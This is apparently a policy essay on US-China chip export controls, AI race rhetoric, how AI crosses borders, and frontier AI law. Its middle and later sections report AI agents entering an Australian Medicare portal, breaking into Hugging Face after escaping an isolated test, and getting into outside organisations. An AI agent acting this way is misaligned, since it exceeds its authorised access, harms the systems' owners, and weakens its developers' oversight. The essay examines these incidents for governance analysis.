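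Few of the chips reached their buyers. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

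Bessent attributes the disappointing sales to a "paucity of orders". The queue in Hong Kong suggests instead that companies wanted to import the chips but their government would not let them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also thinks China had largely refused delivery (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the three months to late October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

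One day earlier the bureau had acted against another source of supply, rented chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still pay data centres in Malaysia or Singapore to run their computations. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether renting counted, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The bureau now maintains that renting had been illegal since 2023, which surprised many companies that had built a business on it.

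The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau names largely military dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and better conventional arms. It exempted recommender systems, which pick products and videos for users, because it sees no comparable threat in them.

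The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, so a customer that stayed under the new limit would have had little more than a third as many chips.

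Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, summed them up as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and a tag on every exported chip to show which country it ends up in.

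### What the controls have done

Nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done without the controls, so the evidence is indirect. The most direct testimony comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the American controls.

Supporters of the controls can read Epoch's seven-month gap as a sign that China would otherwise have caught up, and opponents can read it as a sign that four years of restrictions have failed to push China further back. But the controls were never tight, so the gap is weak evidence of what effective controls would do. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American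 think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but if it is true, Chinese models are even weaker evidence of what effective controls would do.

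The effect on China's own chipmakers is easier to see. James reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time the H200s began to arrive. Bessent could still be right that those chips are years behind, since a weaker product can dominate a market that the stronger one cannot enter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had a commercial interest in selling to China, had long argued that keeping American firms out would help their Chinese competitors.

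US export controls at times plainly feed the rivalry they respond to. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "a typical act of economic coercion" (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, in the state newspaper Global Times), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, Global Times, 2026).

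But three days after the rule came out, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen and the two sides reached their understanding on military AI. So far the controls have damaged trade more than they have blocked talks on safety. In the 2013 race model, the controls have opposing effects, because they are meant to widen the American lead but also raise enmity. Which effect is larger depends on whether the lead grows, and the evidence doesn't settle that.

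### Is the race partly rhetoric?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if there is no race. People who think they are in one are less willing to deliberate slowly or make agreements with the other side, and their preparations may persuade the rival to start racing. Khrushchev's boasts, for example, led the United States to build more missiles.

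In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to superintelligence. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was sprinting towards it, and argued that American policy based on the belief that it was could make that belief true. Many people can also use the belief to support their own positions, including opposite ones, so it offers little guidance on policy. A laboratory can cite China as a reason not to be regulated. Nvidia could cite the race as a reason to sell chips to China, so that the world would keep building with American hardware, while Representative Michael McCaul cited it as a reason to stop the sales, saying that "we are arming China by selling these chips" (Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026)).

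Other sceptics accept that the countries compete but think the goal has been misidentified. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that earlier industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new general-purpose technology through their economies, which were not always the countries that had led in inventing it. On this view, the AI Plus targets matter more than a few months' lead on benchmarks. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at developing them, so its diffusion policy may not succeed.

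The H200 affair supports the sceptics. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others, would be unlikely to leave 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong. Beijing evidently cares more about having its own chip industry than about giving its laboratories every possible advantage this year. The American decision to license the chips does not fit an all-out race either. Washington approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, though far from all of them arrived.

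There are also good arguments that the race is real. China's Politburo told officials in April 2023 to attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. DeepSeek's founder has said this is his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that his firm was aiming beyond it, at superintelligence. Chinese companies that could not buy chips went to considerable trouble to rent them abroad. Turning down American chips can also be a way of competing. If China expects the United States to cut off its supply eventually, it gains by building up its own suppliers first, even if that slows its progress now. A secret state programme also would not appear in published strategies.

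On balance, the evidence shows that the United States and China are increasingly competing over chips, markets and military uses of AI, and that companies in both countries are trying to build the most capable models. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to meet a deadline. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race anyway. American officials say they are in a race, and Chinese officials have to plan as if the Americans mean it.

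### States that cannot lead

Most governments are not competing in the race. They buy AI chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of the leading models available to them are American or Chinese. Their AI strategies are attempts to cope with this dependence.

The European Union has responded by trying to own more computing power. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, although Europe makes no comparable chips itself. In the same year Britain promised to increase its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and said it wanted to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". France has plentiful nuclear electricity and its own model developer, Mistral. President Macron used both to attract €109 billion of promised investment, much of it from the United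 Arab Emirates. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy. Abu Dhabi agreed with Washington in 2025 to build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, and Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain. Both plans depend on American export licences.

Washington has organised some of these countries into Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members affirm that a reliable supply chain is indispensable to their economic security. According to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the summer of 2026, and 35 economies had signed a looser statement on AI opportunity. Bean considers Pax Silica the best grouping available, but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United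 States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group of countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to ANI, the signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They agreed to set up working groups to protect critical technologies and infrastructure and to prevent sensitive knowledge from leaking (Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, though both are part of the supply chain.

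Erez Askal, who heads Israel's AI directorate, described the arrangement as "Collaborative Sovereignty", reasoning that a small country can keep its technological independence only through alliances. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

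Joining the San Francisco group did not protect every signatory from new American chip controls. The day after the signing, Washington released its rule on remote access and put Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips bound for those countries now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, and Israeli chip designers without prior approval faced immediate disruption. When the rule took effect on 19 November, four days after the signing, three of the nine partners faced new restrictions. The bureau added that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.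 Malaysia, which is not in the group, had already begun to adjust. That month its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

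## Whether one country's rules can contain AI that crosses borders

American export controls can affect a data centre in Malaysia because somebody has to ship chips there. Most other ways AI crosses borders involve no physical goods that customs officers could stop. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude in *The AI power paradox* that there is "little use in regulating AI in some countries if it remains unregulated in ...", and that its governance "can have no gaps". If they are right, a national AI law achieves little until nearly every country has a similar one.

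### How AI and its harms leave a country

AI crosses borders most simply when a developer publishes a model's weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its GLM models, and anyone abroad can download them. If the Chinese government later banned a model, the foreign copies would still work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as "persistent and irreversible". Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the model's guardrails. But people abroad can also use such models to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.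 On safety, it didn't*.

A leak or theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. Meta meant Llama-1 for approved researchers only, but the model leaked in 2023.

A developer can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Researchers at Stanford University did this openly in 2023, when they spent less than $600 to train a small version of Llama on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, though it did not publish that evidence at the time. Companies struggle to prevent distillation because the questions can look like any other heavy user's.

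People can also use a model or a data centre from abroad. Chinese companies, for example, rented advanced chips in South-East Asia. In November 2025 Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models in China, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Regulators also have trouble controlling services that come in from abroad. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but this could not affect Italians who had already downloaded the weights.

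There is much less evidence of companies moving to places with laxer rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. Leaving a market is easier than moving a laboratory, which needs specialised staff, a great deal of electricity and chips whose export the United States controls.

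The newest way for AI to cross borders is through agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as searching websites and running programs. An agent can connect to a foreign computer as easily as to a domestic one, without a person sending or fetching anything.

### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products. The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

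| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then gets into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
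| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The damage appears to have been small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records (BOL News, *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

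The delay alarmed the Australian government more. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". Marles had even met Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to report it to the government, which took nine more to inform the prime minister's office.

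The 29 days are the part that a legal duty to report could most easily have shortened, but OpenAI had no such duty. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify and that they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But a reporting law does not help while the company itself does not know what its agent has done. Australia's own monitoring had also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would look into why.

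There were other cases. *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg) reports that in late September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities. The company expected its review to take months more. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's risky AI agents crossed another line*, most of the cases were minor, and some involved only an agent posting text where nobody had asked it to. Researchers at Transluce, an AI non-profit, spotted a more serious case, a failed attempt on a US Department of Education website.

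The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. With a threshold that high, neither government would have to mention an incident like the one in Australia.

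### Sum of efforts, weakest link and best shot

Bremmer and Suleyman's demand for rules without gaps depends on how the actions of many countries combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, separated three ways in which individual efforts can add up to a public good, meaning something that benefits everybody whether or not they paid for it. If xᵢ is the effort of country i and X is the protection that everyone gets, the three rules are:

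- Sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Every contribution counts equally, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of dike on his own land, and the sea comes in at the weakest point.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Only the most successful effort matters.

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applies the same distinctions to states. His best-shot examples include satellite positioning and a missile system that could deflect an asteroid, which one rich country could build for everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it.

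The difference between a weakest-link problem and a sum-of-efforts problem is large even when the participants are very reliable. Suppose that 20 states each have a 99 per cent chance of complying, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so in a weakest-link problem the agreement has an 18 per cent chance of failing completely. In a sum-of-efforts problem, one state's failure to comply reduces the total by 5 per cent, and the average loss is 1 per cent.

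If each state has a 99 per cent chance of holding firm each year, the chance that all 20 hold firm for ten years is about 13 per cent. For the agreement to be 99 per cent reliable for one year, each state would have to be 99.95 per cent reliable. Reducing the number of states that matter helps a great deal, since the chance that two states at 99 per cent both hold firm for a year is 98 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that states act independently, which real states do not. If the same events make all of them more or less cautious, the chance that all 20 hold firm for a year is higher than the 82 per cent calculated for independent states.

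A weakest-link problem also gives each party a stronger reason to do its share. A country that neglects its share of emission cuts saves the full cost and bears only a small part of the damage, whereas a citizen who neglects his dike floods his own land. Hirshleifer concluded that people free-ride less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and most under best shot, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers and found the predicted pattern.

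On this theory, governments should be more willing to cooperate on AI than on the climate, because protection is only as strong as the weakest country's contribution. But each player's best choice still depends on what he expects of the others, as in the stag hunt. A citizen who expects his neighbour to build only one metre of dike wastes his money if he builds three, because the water will come in over the lower section. In later experiments, many groups stayed at a low level of effort even when one member tried to lead.

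The islanders also all agree that flooding is bad and that a low dike causes it. A government that thinks the danger of an AI model is exaggerated, or that expects to gain more than it loses by releasing it, has no such reason to hold the model back. Some governments may also want to enforce the rule but be unable to, because they do not control the company or criminal group that breaks it.

### When one model is enough

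Bremmer and Suleyman claim that "it will take just one malign or 'breakout' model to wreak havoc". The claim is most plausible for engineered diseases. If a model gave one group the help it needed to make a dangerous pathogen, the infection could spread to other countries whatever their rules, and a vaccine would take time to develop. The claim would also be true of a system that copied itself and escaped human control, a danger they call speculative.

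Other harms on their list depend on how many people use AI and for what. A model cannot cause mass unemployment unless many employers adopt it. Each country can regulate hiring software or police surveillance at home, even if its neighbours do not. Propaganda is closer to a sum of efforts, because each new source adds to what is already there.

The claim also depends on who can build such a model, and the most capable systems still come from a few companies in very few countries. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks with 159, and the other top places also went to American models whose developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, though the uncertainty ranges around these scores overlap. An agreement between the United States and China would have covered the makers of all these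 models. The chain therefore has far fewer than 20 links for the newest and most dangerous capabilities, at least until other developers catch up.

### How quickly open models catch up

In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that open models would take two or three years to catch up. They meant the estimate to show how fast AI would spread, but open models caught up much sooner.

Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists much shorter average lags since then, of about three months in a study from October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. Bremmer and Suleyman expected a lag of two to three years.

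Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind the frontier in their ability to attack computer systems. Epoch put this lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had estimated four to seven months that summer, down from a previous six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, so these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside providers that can degrade their performance. If the true lag were eight months, it would still be a third of the lower figure from 2023.

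The short lag between the leading companies' models and open models strengthens the case that AI spreads easily, but it also limits what even a perfect agreement among those companies could achieve. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld a dangerous model and the publishers of open models were not part of the deal, a comparable open model would be delayed by only months.

Running the copy would also be fairly easy. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. Australia plans to include open-weight models in its mandatory assessments, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Its regulator could then warn people about a dangerous model but could not withdraw copies abroad.

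### Defences that countries can share

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. In April 2026, it tested two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured. At a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, so defenders had until then to prepare.

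If one company finds a flaw in widely used software and fixes it, users everywhere can install the fix. This makes finding the flaw a best-shot problem, in which one capable defender can protect many countries that have no AI industry. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, considers this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Even when a repair exists, organisations remain exposed until they install it. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Shared defences therefore weaken the claim that one bad model is enough, but mainly for harms that people can repair quickly, and they help less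 as the lag gets shorter.

### Ozone, climate, nuclear weapons and AI

Governments have dealt with other dangers that cross borders, and the differences help to show which parts of the AI problem are new.

| | Ozone layer | Climate | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Countries that make or use a small group of chemicals | All large emitters | States able to make nuclear material, and their suppliers | For now, mainly the United States and China; later, anyone with a capable open model |
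| What one defector can do | Delay the layer's recovery | Add its own emissions to the total | Threaten cities and prompt its neighbours to arm | Release a model that nobody can recall, or let agents loose on foreign systems |
| How visible cheating is | High: instruments detect the gases in the air | Fairly high for fossil fuels, lower for farming and forests | Moderate: states have hidden plants, but tests and large sites are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible, but copied files and the purpose of a training run are not |
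| Who controls the technology | Chemical companies under government licence | Millions of companies and households | Governments | Mostly private companies |

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the encouraging precedent, and it succeeded in large part because violations leave a detectable trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The ozone layer could recover from those violations, but a published AI model would remain in circulation even after its source had been found and punished.

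Before a model is published, frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons, because only a few actors can build it and they need large, expensive facilities. Bremmer and Suleyman reject the nuclear comparison because AI is far easier to copy and private companies control it. Their objection is strong for finished models but weaker for training new ones, the stage at which the United States or China could act alone. An American law that kept a dangerous model closed would protect people in every country until someone else built an equivalent. Australia has no comparable way to protect itself. It can secure its own portals and demand reports from companies that want to do business there, but the decision to let the agent loose was made in the United States.

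## Which laws cover frontier AI, and what they leave out

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, though the company whose agent got into the Medicare portal is based there. The binding rules for developers come from the European Union, some American states and a few Asian governments. The table lists the main ones, all of which already apply except New York's.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
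|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies anywhere that put such models on the EU market | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the riskiest models, also assess and reduce dangers and report serious incidents | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, above all those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
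| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Control content; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
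| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies whose AI affects Korean users or the Korean market | Label generated content, manage the risks of the largest models and of "high-impact" uses | 30 million won, about $20,000 | January 2026 |

A company with annual sales of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million in penalties, while South Korea's maximum penalty would be negligible for a company that size.

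Britain is not in the table because it has no law that puts requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Its government promised such requirements in July 2024, but for now AISI tests models with the companies' consent.

### How Europe enforces its rules

The EU sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on training compute, the provider must also test it, reduce its dangers and protect it from theft. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

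For a year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Its AI Office first asks for information, and if the answers are inadequate, it can examine the model and open proceedings. An implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how companies must give access and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

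The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. Some requests asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published their training-data summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance. Those companies had ignored the duty to publish for a year while nobody could enforce it, which suggests that a law achieves little without enforcement.

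The AI Office is small for its task. In June it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

### The American fight over state laws

California and New York regulate frontier developers because Congress has not. For more than a year, Republicans in Washington have tried to stop states from doing this. The Senate rejected the most direct attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

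None of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But the administration can discourage legislators. A bill in Utah's House would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law despite the technology industry's objections.

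Congress could limit state regulation of frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main areas that California and New York regulate.

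On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of changes that would let states keep stricter laws, with the federal law replacing only weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. Trump could veto whatever it passes, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

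### Treaties and declarations

The one general treaty on AI, beyond national laws, is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan have all signed. It takes effect once five signatories, including three members of the Council, have ratified it, but none had done so a year after it opened.

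The convention obliges governments to make sure that AI is developed and used in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no specific duties for frontier developers, and each government may choose how far to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence at all. China did not take part in the negotiations.

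Other international texts are wider but not binding. They include the OECD's 2019 AI principles, the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers, and the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Renata Dwan, who worked on the compact and is now at the UN Foundation, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that UNESCO's 2021 text on AI ethics has the most signatories of any. She also recalled that during the compact's negotiation, some developing countries distrusted talk of AI safety because they feared richer states would use it to deny them the technology.

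### Models that never leave the company

The first serious legal dispute about the AI Act is whether European law covers a model that a company uses only internally. A company can run a dangerous model for months without selling it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

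The case against coverage relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its test in an isolated environment. The agent got out through a previously unknown flaw in caching software, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The argument that the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models depends on what counts as putting a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model is on the market if its maker builds it into a system that the maker sells or puts into service. An exception for models that serve purely internal purposes does not apply to models with systemic risk. A laboratory whose most powerful model helps to run its commercial products could therefore have duties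 under the Act even if no customer can use that model directly. It is less clear that the Act covers a research model on American servers that supports no product in Europe.

The Commission has taken a middle position. One of its officials said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This lets the Commission act after an accident but does little to prevent one, because a developer would not know that it had to follow the rules until its precautions had failed.

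The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had got into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January and thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies. The Hugging Face attack also took place in July, when the duties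 already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them.

California law closes part of the gap on internal use. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the company must regularly send summaries of its risk assessments to the state. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Chinese law leaves the gap open because Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

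### Armies and intelligence services

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that companies or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that also sells the same system to civilians must still comply for those sales. Verfassungsblog argues that the boundary is uncertain in police work because governments and courts find it hard to separate national security from ordinary public security. South Korea's act has a similar exemption.

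*Recital 24*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives two reasons for excluding military and national security uses from the EU's AI Act. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and military matters belong under public international law. The second reason depends on international law being able to regulate military AI, but in November 2026 governments failed to agree even to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

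Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members hold a review conference only every five years. Before the conference in Geneva this November, government experts drafted "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to spend one year turning them into a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations.

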